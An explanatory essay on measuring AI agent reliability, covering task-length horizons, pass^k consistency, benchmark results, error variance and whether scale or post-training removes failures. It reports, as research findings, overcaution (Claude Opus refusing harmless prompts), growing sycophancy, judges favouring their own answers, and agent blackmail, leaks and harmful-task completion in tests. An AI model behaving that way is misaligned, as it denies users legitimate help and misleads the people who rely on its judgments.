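Half the time is a low standard for most work. To estimate horizons at higher standards, the philosopher Toby Ord borrowed a model from survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of human working time. This is a constant hazard rate, and the chance of completing a task of length t is then

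S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

where T is the 50% horizon. T works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a half chance of completing Monday's work has a quarter chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so doubling the length squares the success rate.

Solving the formula for the length at success rate p gives T × ln(p)/ln(0.5), where T is the length at 50% success. At 80% success, the length is 0.32T, or about a third of T. This fits with the fact that three stretches with an 80% chance of success each have a 51% chance (0.8³) of all succeeding. At 99%, the length is about a seventieth of T, and each additional nine (99.9% and so on) divides it by about ten. Sinha and colleagues use the same mathematics, but with steps instead of minutes of human time.

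If the hazard halves every seven months, the horizon at every success rate doubles every seven months. METR found nearly the same doubling time at 80% as at 50%. The 99% horizon stays about six doublings behind the 50% horizon, which is a delay of nearly four years at seven months per doubling, or a little over two years at the more recent doubling time of 131 days.

Ord offered a constant hazard rate as a simple starting point that fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, and listed what might contradict it. Human results already contradicted it. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate would predict less than 1% success on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

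In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis for AI agents too, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton added one parameter, k, which turns the formula into

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

The hazard is constant when k = 1 and falls as tasks get longer when k is below 1. The estimates of k for AI models clustered around 0.6, and every one was significantly below 1. The estimate for people was about 0.37.

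The table compares both versions with METR's original estimates for two models. The 80% figure for GPT-5 comes from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts that follow METR's results.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, METR | 80% horizon, constant hazard | 80% horizon, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes | 21 minutes |

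The rule of a third is close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but puts GPT-5's 80% horizon much too high. GPT-5's 99% horizon would be two minutes under a constant hazard and seven seconds with k = 0.6. Ord notes that METR's own type of curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and implies a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, so nobody really knows what length of task agents can complete 99% of the time. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

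A falling hazard doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments with running totals, where errors became more frequent as the work went on, because METR's data compare different tasks of different lengths and don't record when an agent went wrong within one. The hazard can appear to fall because some tasks are easier per minute than others, a possibility Ord had already mentioned. Agents fail early on the hard ones, so the long tasks they complete are mostly of the easier kind.

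METR's figures for GPT-5 suggest that its chance of success varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would succeed on all of six attempts for fewer than 2% of tasks. A 50% horizon therefore reflects both which tasks an agent can do and how much its results vary from run to run.

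### How the horizon can grow while agents stay unreliable

Suppose an agent's 50% horizon grows from one hour to 16 hours, which takes about 17 months if it doubles every 131 days. The table shows how often the agent would still fail at a task that takes a person one hour.

| 50% horizon | Failure rate, constant hazard | Failure rate, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 16% | 26% |
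| 16 hours | 4% | 12% |

With k = 0.6, a sixteenfold increase in the horizon cuts failures on the same task only to about a quarter of their previous rate. One attempt in eight still fails, even though this calculation assumes no error floor and no slowdown in progress. People also rarely keep giving a better agent the same work. If they always give it tasks as long as its horizon, it will keep failing half the time, however fast the horizon grows.

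Other failures don't depend on task length. If 15% of requests are too vague or lack a necessary file, the 80% horizon shrinks from a third of the 50% horizon to about a ninth, even with a constant hazard. If more than 20% of requests have these problems, even the shortest tasks succeed less than 80% of the time.

This may explain part of a gap that Naam (2026) describes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam compared figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own use of AI with METR's trend, extended to newer models using a general index of ability. The extended trend gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model in September 2026, while Naam's figures for real research work imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the gap narrowed from more than a hundredfold to a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for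 Google. The 26.7 hours are an extrapolation, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But the extrapolation alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, and METR itself finds that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

Other reports from late 2026 also found that long work still needs supervision. Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work and found that none met its standard for employees. Fortune (2026) reported that agents at OpenAI successfully completed tasks that took them four to eight hours, but a person had to step in at least once in more than half of those tasks.

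## Do larger models give the right answer every time?

Suppose two agents each complete half of 100 tasks on average. Agent A completes the same 50 tasks on every run, while agent B has a 50% chance of completing each task on each run. A user can learn which tasks not to give agent A, but any result from agent B may be wrong. GPT-5's results on long tasks were a mixture of these two patterns. The same distinction applies to short questions.

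### Right at least once, or right every time

Two measures distinguish the agents. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent B | 50% | 94% | 6% |

A high pass@k is useful when something can pick out the successful attempt, as automatic tests do for code. When every attempt has consequences, pass^k matters more. Tau-bench (2024), an early benchmark to use pass^k, has an agent serve simulated customers who want refunds or changed bookings.

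To estimate the two measures, researchers run a model n times on a question and count the right answers, c. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With six attempts there are 15 ways to choose four.

| Right answers out of 6 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
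| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One wrong answer in six leaves pass@4 at 100% but cuts pass^4 to a third.

### Sixteen right answers in a row

*Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind benchmark, applies both measures to easy questions. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, each made up of an original and three variants with changed names, wording or layout. One family shows a coloured sign and asks for the colours of certain letters, such as the third letter of each word. More than half of the prompts include an image. People answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly, typically taking about a minute on each. Kelly and colleagues gave each prompt to 18 models, six times per model, without tools.

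The strictest score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, for 16 right answers out of 16. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

This drop is smaller than it would be if errors were random. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts, so with random errors it would get 16 right answers in a row only 70% of the time. It does better because it tends to fail on the same prompts. It solved 97.9% of prompts at least once in four attempts and 97.5% on all four, so nearly the same 2% or so of prompts fail each time. These prompts are spread over enough families to cause failures in 7.6% of them.

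Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely fail for lack of ability, since they get at least one answer right in almost every family. But one right answer in 16 is very weak evidence that a model can solve every prompt in a family. A model that always solves three prompts and never solves the fourth would meet this standard, although it evidently can't do the fourth. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and only the other half is inconsistency in the sense of agent B.

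Models from different companies also tend to fail on the same prompt. In one family of four prompts about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same one. That prompt produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three together produced 11. This suggests that something in that prompt's picture or wording is hard for current models in general.

People might not manage 16 right answers in a row either. Someone who erred at random at the human testers' rate of 9.2% would do so 21% of the time. Each tester answered a prompt only once, so the study can't show whether people are more consistent than the models.

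### Fast models and flagship models

The companies sell their models in tiers, from fast and cheap to large and expensive. GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5 are fast models. The table gives results at each model's highest tested level of reasoning.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
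| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 89.4% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 94.5% | 89.2% | 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |

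The fast models do far worse on every measure. Inconsistency can be measured by the gap between pass@4 and pass^4, which is close to zero for a model that always gets the same result. From GPT-6 Luna to GPT-6 Astra, the error rate on single attempts falls from 25.2% to 3.2% and the gap falls from 24.5 to 3.1 points, a drop of 87% in both. From Claude Haiku 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, the error rate falls by 60% and the gap by 71%. On these questions, inconsistency declines at least as fast as the overall error rate.

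The share of spoiled families falls more slowly, by 78% from Luna to Astra. The same happens with long tasks in which every step must be right.

Higher-tier models don't always score higher. Gemini 4 Neon, from Google's middle tier, scored higher than the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored higher than the more expensive Claude Opus 5.5, though both differences are within the margin of error. Opus refused to answer some harmless prompts. If every refusal and cut-off answer counted as right, Opus would trail Sonnet by 2.6 points instead of 4.6.

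A tier is also only a rough measure of size, because Kelly and colleagues give no parameter counts and updates within a tier can bring large gains. Claude Fable's family pass^4 rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2. That 24-point gain is three quarters of the gap between Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

### More reasoning helps with text more than with images

Kelly and colleagues also ran the models with less reasoning. With little reasoning, most models could still solve at least one prompt in nearly every family, but many became much less dependable. Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 was 63.1% at low effort and 80.5% at high effort. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no reasoning, 36.6% with a little and 44.7% with a lot, so a little reasoning brought most of the benefit.

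The next table gives family pass^4 at low and highest effort for two groups of prompts. The first group is mostly text tasks, such as sorting, arithmetic, and writing under a formatting rule. The second group requires reading an image.

| Model | Mathematics and procedures | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% to 98.3% | 83.7% to 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% to 97.5% | 66.8% to 69.9% |
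| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.9% to 85.3% | 35.9% to 55.7% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 85.5% to 93.3% | 62.1% to 47.9% |

Across the 18 models, extra reasoning raised the average score by 28.5 points on following constraints but by 1.9 on counting objects. A likely reason is that a model can recheck a written step, but reasoning about a picture in words doesn't recover a detail that the model missed when it processed the image. Visual mistakes account for 73% of all wrong answers, most often a misjudged position or direction, or a miscount. People showed the opposite pattern in the human tests, where they were most accurate on images and least accurate on mathematics and procedures.

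Reasoning doesn't prevent every error in text answers either. In 42 of the 132 failures on simple text procedures, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

### Questions that had already defeated a model

The benchmark's failure rates can't be taken as rates for everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They used the same rule for the variants, but with seven models.

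An invented example shows how much the average failure rate can rise when only questions that produce a failure are kept. Suppose that, for every model, 900 of 1,000 candidate questions have a failure rate of 0.1% per attempt and the other 100 have a failure rate of 10%. The average failure rate is 1.1%. If five models each attempt every question four times, each question gets 20 attempts, and about 18 of the 900 easier questions and 88 of the 100 harder ones will produce at least one failure. The average failure rate on these remaining questions is 8.3%, although no model has changed.

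The selection may also exaggerate the difference between tiers. One of the five models was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a fast model, so the benchmark can include prompts that are difficult only for small models.

The choice of prompts is less likely to explain the progress of newer models. If a model scored badly mainly because it had helped choose the prompts, similar models that hadn't helped should do much better. GPT-5.5, which was on the panel, scored 51.7% on family pass^4, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not, scored only slightly higher, at 54.2%. The rise to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore probably a real improvement on questions of this kind.

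### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

Results are less favourable for agents that act over many steps. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve measures for them.

| Dimension | What the measures cover |
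|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change, or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a Brier score that combines the two |
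| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average can hide a rare disaster.

The researchers ran tasks from two benchmarks five times each. They used 26 airline tasks from tau-bench, leaving out 24 with known errors, and 165 GAIA tasks, which require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps. Where they could, they set the models to always choose the most probable token, but results still differed between runs. Small rounding differences in the servers' arithmetic can change which token is most probable.

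Over the 24 months, accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that tau-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, while open-ended tasks allow more ways to fail. Because the comparison covers only two benchmarks, other differences between them could also explain the gap.

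Agents usually chose the same kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. They coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, and less well with reworded instructions. Their stated confidence is now closer to their actual success rates, but it is still a poor guide to which tasks they got wrong. The most accurate agent in the tracker got 80% of tasks right but scored 0.54 on telling its successes from its failures, where random confidence would score 0.5.

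### Are the measures independent of accuracy?

The most direct statement about scale in the study is that larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but that smaller ones were often as consistent or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more. The formula for consistency of outcomes offers a simpler explanation. For a task with success rate p, it is

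(2p − 1)²

which gives the following scores over five runs.

| Successes in 5 runs | Consistency of outcome |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

An agent that fails every task on every run has a perfect consistency score. A small model that nearly always fails may therefore look more consistent than a better one that sometimes succeeds. The tracker's data roughly fit this pattern. The least accurate agent gets 16.7% of tasks right and has a consistency of 0.80. An agent with 50.3% right has the lowest consistency, 0.55, and one with 79.0% right has the highest, 0.87. For someone who wants the right answer every time, pass^k is a better measure because it gives no credit for consistent failure.

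Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of raw accuracy. But the correlation between accuracy and the overall reliability score, calculated from the tracker's table, is about 0.92 across the 15 agents. Accuracy's correlation with predictability is 0.93, with consistency of outcome 0.43, and with robustness only 0.31. The link with predictability is partly built into the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between an agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that is always 90% confident scores 0.43 if it gets 30% of tasks right and 0.83 if it gets 80% right, although its confidence is no better at distinguishing successes from failures.

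This weakens the claim that reliability is separate from accuracy and lags behind it. The two trends are also hard to compare directly, because even the worst agent scores 0.69 on reliability, which leaves less room for improvement. The most accurate agent's gap to a perfect score is 76% smaller than the least accurate agent's in accuracy, and 52% smaller in reliability. Reliability still improves less than accuracy, but the difference is smaller than a nearly flat line on a chart suggests.

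Rabanser and colleagues argue that a capable model is sure to be reliable only when its accuracy is nearly perfect. Whatever the faults of their combined score, agents A and B show that below that level, two equally accurate agents can behave very differently.

The trend over time is weak evidence about the effect of scale, because release date is a poor proxy for size. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, came out after Gemini 3.1 Pro but belongs to a faster and cheaper tier. The 15 models also differ in whether they reason at length.

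### Scattered errors and repeated errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, come closer to isolating size. They wanted to know whether the failures of very capable AI would look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like an industrial accident. To find out, they split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error from a wrong average answer, and variance is the error from answers that scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 when a model makes the same error every time and 1 when its errors average out to zero.

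In the example below, four invented models each answer a question ten times, and the right answer is A. Each answer becomes a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, so "A" is (1, 0, 0, 0). Half the squared distance between an answer and the right one is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, so its average over the ten answers is the error rate. Bias² is half the squared distance between the model's average answer and the right one. If a model answers A four times and B six times, its average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), and bias² is half of 0.6² + 0.6², or 0.36. The error rate is 0.6, and the remaining 0.24 is variance.

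| Model | Answers | Error rate | Bias² | Variance | Scattered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | B ten times | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Leaning | A 4, B 6 | 60% | 0.36 | 0.24 | 40% |
| Erratic | A 4, B 2, C 2, D 2 | 60% | 0.24 | 0.36 | 60% |
| Mostly right | A 9, B 1 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The mostly right model has the highest scattered share but by far the fewest errors, and its variance is only a quarter of the erratic model's. The share describes what kind of errors a model makes, so it can rise while scattered errors become rarer. When a question has only one tempting wrong answer, the share equals the success rate, so it rises as the model improves.

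Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of the split based on log-probabilities, but squared errors gave similar results. They sampled at least 30 answers per question. To study size, they tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on questions from MMLU, which they sorted by difficulty, measured by how long the largest model reasoned about each one. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty and improved fastest on the hardest questions. The scattered share also fell with size on easy questions, but it stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy.

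The results on easy questions agree with *Humanity's First Exam*, where GPT-6.2 Astra makes few errors and nearly all of them are repeats. The results on hard questions don't mean that larger models give more erratic answers overall, because scattered errors can become less frequent even as they make up a larger share of all errors. If the error rate falls from 40% to 20% while the share of errors that are scattered rises from 50% to 60%, scattered errors fall from 20% to 12% of answers, and repeated errors fall from 20% to 8%.

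A small controlled experiment showed the same pattern more clearly. Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that their ability to identify the minimum improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably. This is good evidence that variance can fall more slowly than bias when networks differ mainly in size, but the task is far simpler than the work people give to language models.

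The firmest result is that in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, the scattered share was higher on questions that took more reasoning. This was partly because those questions were harder, but answers to the same question were also more scattered when their reasoning was longer than usual, even though their accuracy was almost the same. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget reduced the scattered share slightly. Long reasoning that arises without a larger budget may be a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong.

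The split matters in practice because majority voting can reduce scattered errors but not repeated ones. Taking the majority of three answers cuts the mostly right model's error rate from 10% to 2.8%, but it raises the leaning model's from 60% to 65% and leaves the stubborn model wrong every time. Voting also has to happen before anyone acts on an answer, so it comes too late if an agent has already issued a refund or deleted a file.

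## What removes a failure: scale, or changes in training and tools?

Voting among a model's answers can't remove an error that the model makes every time. Yet many errors that were famous a few years ago, such as miscounting the letters in a word, have nearly disappeared. Over the same years, developers made models larger, changed how they trained them, and gave them tools such as web search, so working out which change removed which failure takes some care.

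### Fifty findings, retested

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models. They used 20 models, small and large, that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend of the effect against release date and divided the trend's value on 30 September 2026 by the effect in the original paper. A ratio of 1 means the effect is as strong as it was, and 0 means it is gone. They called a finding expired if the ratio was 0.2 or less, and otherwise weakened, persisting or strengthened, depending on how much of the effect remained.

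| Result | Findings | Share | What they concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of a long text, fabricating citations, abandoning a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Two-step questions, instructions spread over several turns, invented names of software packages, social biases, jailbreaks |
| Persisted | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgments |
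| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Judges that favour their own answers, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

Fabricated citations are the clearest evidence that failures do not always last. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's short literature reviews were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented a citation, though some other models still do. In the commentary *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) describes the best models' fabrication rate as at or near zero.

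A failure can persist after the finding has "expired", though. If the ratio compares the raw percentages, a finding that started at 55% expires once the trend falls to 11%. A user would still notice that rate, and an error floor could be anywhere below it. Because the trend covers all the models, a finding can also expire while the effect stays strong in a few of them.

Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news article on the study, that expired findings lasted about 16 months on average. Overlong reasoning about simple arithmetic disappeared after a month and a half, while models' descriptions of Black women as resilient persisted for more than three years. The average excludes the 28 findings that had not expired, so it understates how long a failure typically lasts. About 60% of the failures were still noticeable two years after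 publication.

Once papers have made a failure well known, developers can train a model on that exact task. This removes the failure on the original test questions, whether or not it fixes the underlying weakness.

The three effects that grew are models' tendencies to favour their own answers when grading, to adjust their praise of a text to what the user says about it, and to choose some numbers far too often when asked for a random one. Three out of 50 could partly be noise in the fitted trends, but there is separate support for the first. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce this favouritism and could make it worse.

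Performance on some practical tasks has barely improved. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) found that newer models were only marginally better at deciding which papers belong in a literature review. Most of the new models ran at low reasoning effort, which may have limited their performance.

Much of the published literature describes models that are already old. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 published comparisons of language models and found that the median model was 15.6 months old when the results appeared online. In 2026, 69% of the comparisons used models at least a year old. A failure reported in a new journal article may therefore no longer occur in current models.

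### Why release dates can't identify the cause

Suppose that a failure rate falls both with training compute, C, and with everything else that developers improve over time, t, in years:

F = K × C^(−b) × e^(−ct)

Here b is the effect of scale, as before, and c is the yearly effect of better data, post-training and tools. If developers multiply their training compute by g every year, the logarithm of the failure rate falls each year by

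b × ln(g) + c

A chart of failures against release date shows only the combined effect of scale and other changes. Suppose a failure rate halves every year, a fall of 0.69 in its natural logarithm, while compute grows fourfold. If b, the exponent on compute, is 0.15, about the value for Chinchilla's reducible loss, scale accounts for 0.21 of the 0.69 and the other changes for the rest. If b is 0.5, scale accounts for all of it. The chart looks the same in both cases. Queen and Zou's trends can't separate the two effects either.

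To separate the effect of scale from the effect of changes in training and tools, a researcher has to hold one of them fixed. Comparing models of different sizes from one family, trained in the same way, shows the effect of scale. Comparing models of the same size from different years shows the effect of changes in training and tools, and comparing two versions of the same base model that differ only in post-training isolates the effect of post-training.

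An early experiment combined two of these comparisons. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) asked models to remove offensive words from a sentence, given written feedback. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four sizes of GPT-3 and for the instruction-trained InstructGPT versions.

| Model | 350 million | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
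| GPT-3 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 8.7% | 38.5% |
| InstructGPT | 1.6% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 35.6% |

Size accounted for nearly all the difference in failure rates. Instruction training helped slightly at 1.3 billion parameters, hurt at 6.7 billion, and had no clear effect at 175 billion, where the gap of 2.9 points is about one and a half standard errors. The largest model still failed more than 60% of the time.

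Comparisons across years give more mixed evidence. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave each model a single capability score based on 12 tests. Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored −1.86, and its successor, Llama 3 with 8 billion, scored 1.10. That 2.96-point gain is almost as large as the 3.48-point gap between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The 8-billion version also outscored Falcon, an older model with 40 billion parameters, which scored 0.54. However, models of similar size can still differ in scale, because developers now train small models on far more text. Patel and Han's small experiments, which measured how much computing power newer data and methods save, are a cleaner test of c.

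A later version of a model can also be worse. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, used AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks over several steps. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters met 22% of the grading criteria for those tasks. Llama 3.3 met 61% and is the same size, so parameter count can't explain the difference. Each model ran the test only once, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

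### What post-training changed in 2022

The best-known result for post-training alone comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT. OpenAI started from GPT-3 and trained it with reinforcement learning, using people's judgments of its answers as the signal. Human labellers then compared the models' answers to prompts that customers had sent. They preferred the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, which is about 135 times as large.

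The effect of post-training is easier to interpret when the models are the same size. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. When GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, the figure fell to 71%, so the examples removed about two fifths of InstructGPT's lead over an even split without any training. Many of GPT-3's bad answers came from continuing the prompt instead of treating it as a request, which post-training and good prompts can both correct. Neither gives a small model the knowledge of a large one. The preference rates also don't measure how often the models make false statements.

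This also explains why the two results from 2022 differ so much. GPT-3 could largely follow instructions once it had been shown what was wanted, but the smaller models could not edit a sentence according to feedback, even with instruction training.

Post-training can also create failures. Ren and colleagues found that, on average, chat models had a calibration error 11.5% higher than base models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the chatbot was enthusiastic about any idea, including harmful ones. The company said it had relied too much on users' immediate ratings in post-training, as Губайловский recounts. OpenAI could undo the failure by restoring the earlier version, without changing the model's scale.

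### Which safety tests moved with capability

*Safetywashing* is named after the practice of presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety. To see which safety tests allowed this, Ren and colleagues measured how closely scores on each one followed general ability. They rescaled the models' scores on each of the 12 ability tests to the same mean and spread, then found the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most, the first principal component. It captured 71% of the variation in scores among 26 chat models. A model's capability score is its position along this component.

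They next computed the rank correlation between this score and each safety test, with every test oriented so that higher means safer. For the 21 chat models with known or estimated training compute, they also computed the rank correlation between compute and each test.

| What the test measures | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|
| Moral knowledge (ETHICS) | 82% | 82% |
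| Avoiding popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% | 83% |
| Trick questions selected to fool older models (ANLI) | 82% | 86% |
| Deliberately altered text (AdvGLUE) | 66% | 69% |
| Fair decisions about people (Discrim-Eval) | 33% | 34% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31% | −15% |
| Resisting sycophancy | −67% | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% | −91% |

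Ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the tests in the first four rows behave like ability tests. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, even in base models (a correlation of −66%), so post-training that rewards agreeable answers can't be the whole explanation. The jailbreak correlation is weaker evidence. With 26 independent models, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond ±39% about one time in twenty, and models from the same family aren't independent.

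The choice of metric can decide the result. When Ren and colleagues measured calibration by the Brier score, it had a correlation of 96% with accuracy. With calibration error, which compares stated confidence with the actual success rate, the correlation was only 20%. The reason is that the Brier score, where lower is better, has two parts. For a model's confidence c and its success rate p at that confidence, it averages

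(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The Brier score adds the squared calibration error to a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. A model that is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time scores 0.16, and one that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time scores 0.0475. Lower scores are better, so the second model appears more than three times as good, even though both are perfectly calibrated.

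These results are for models from 2024, and a correlation with compute doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because the models with the most compute also had newer data and post-training. Ren and colleagues expected the pattern to change. If every developer adopts a technique that makes models robust, robustness will start to correlate with capability even though capability didn't produce it. Something like this may have happened with sycophancy. By September 2026, 6 of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception that Queen and Zou tested no longer held, although flattery in line with the user's taste had increased.

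Wang and colleagues asked a similar question about AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. A combined score for knowledge of science and other subjects correlated at 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks. It correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and at 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. In a larger group of about 40 models, these two safety correlations were −0.16 and 0.34. Knowledge was therefore correlated with success at tasks, but had no stable relation to safety.

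A model's developer mattered more than its scale. Among equally knowledgeable models, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the variation in rank on blackmail and leaks, and over half on jailbreaks. These shares are rough because each developer had few models, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that scale determines how a model behaves.

Comparisons of only a few models can mislead. In the study, one pair of safety tests had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. Incompetence can also make a model look safe on AgentHarm, because the test counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. The model with the safest score was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, one of the least knowledgeable in the study.

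### Answer formats, documents and longer reasoning

Some of the largest measured improvements came without changing the model. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers and asked models whether anyone had already studied them. When asked for a judgment, GPT-6 Astra correctly called 98% of them unstudied. In ordinary answers, it said so plainly for only 8% and made the rest sound partly answered. Across all six leading systems, the gap between judgments and ordinary answers was 30 to 90 percentage points. When Zyskind built a fixed answer from GPT-6 Astra's judgment and separate checks of the cited papers, plain reporting rose from 8% to 95%.

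Retrieval also reduces errors, at least factual ones. Web search roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate in tests by Fan and colleagues. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* found that curated evidence also helped with political claims, which suggests that the choice of documents matters as well as access to them. The study relied on one fact-checking organisation, PolitiFact, and mostly on claims older than the test, so breaking news may be harder to check.

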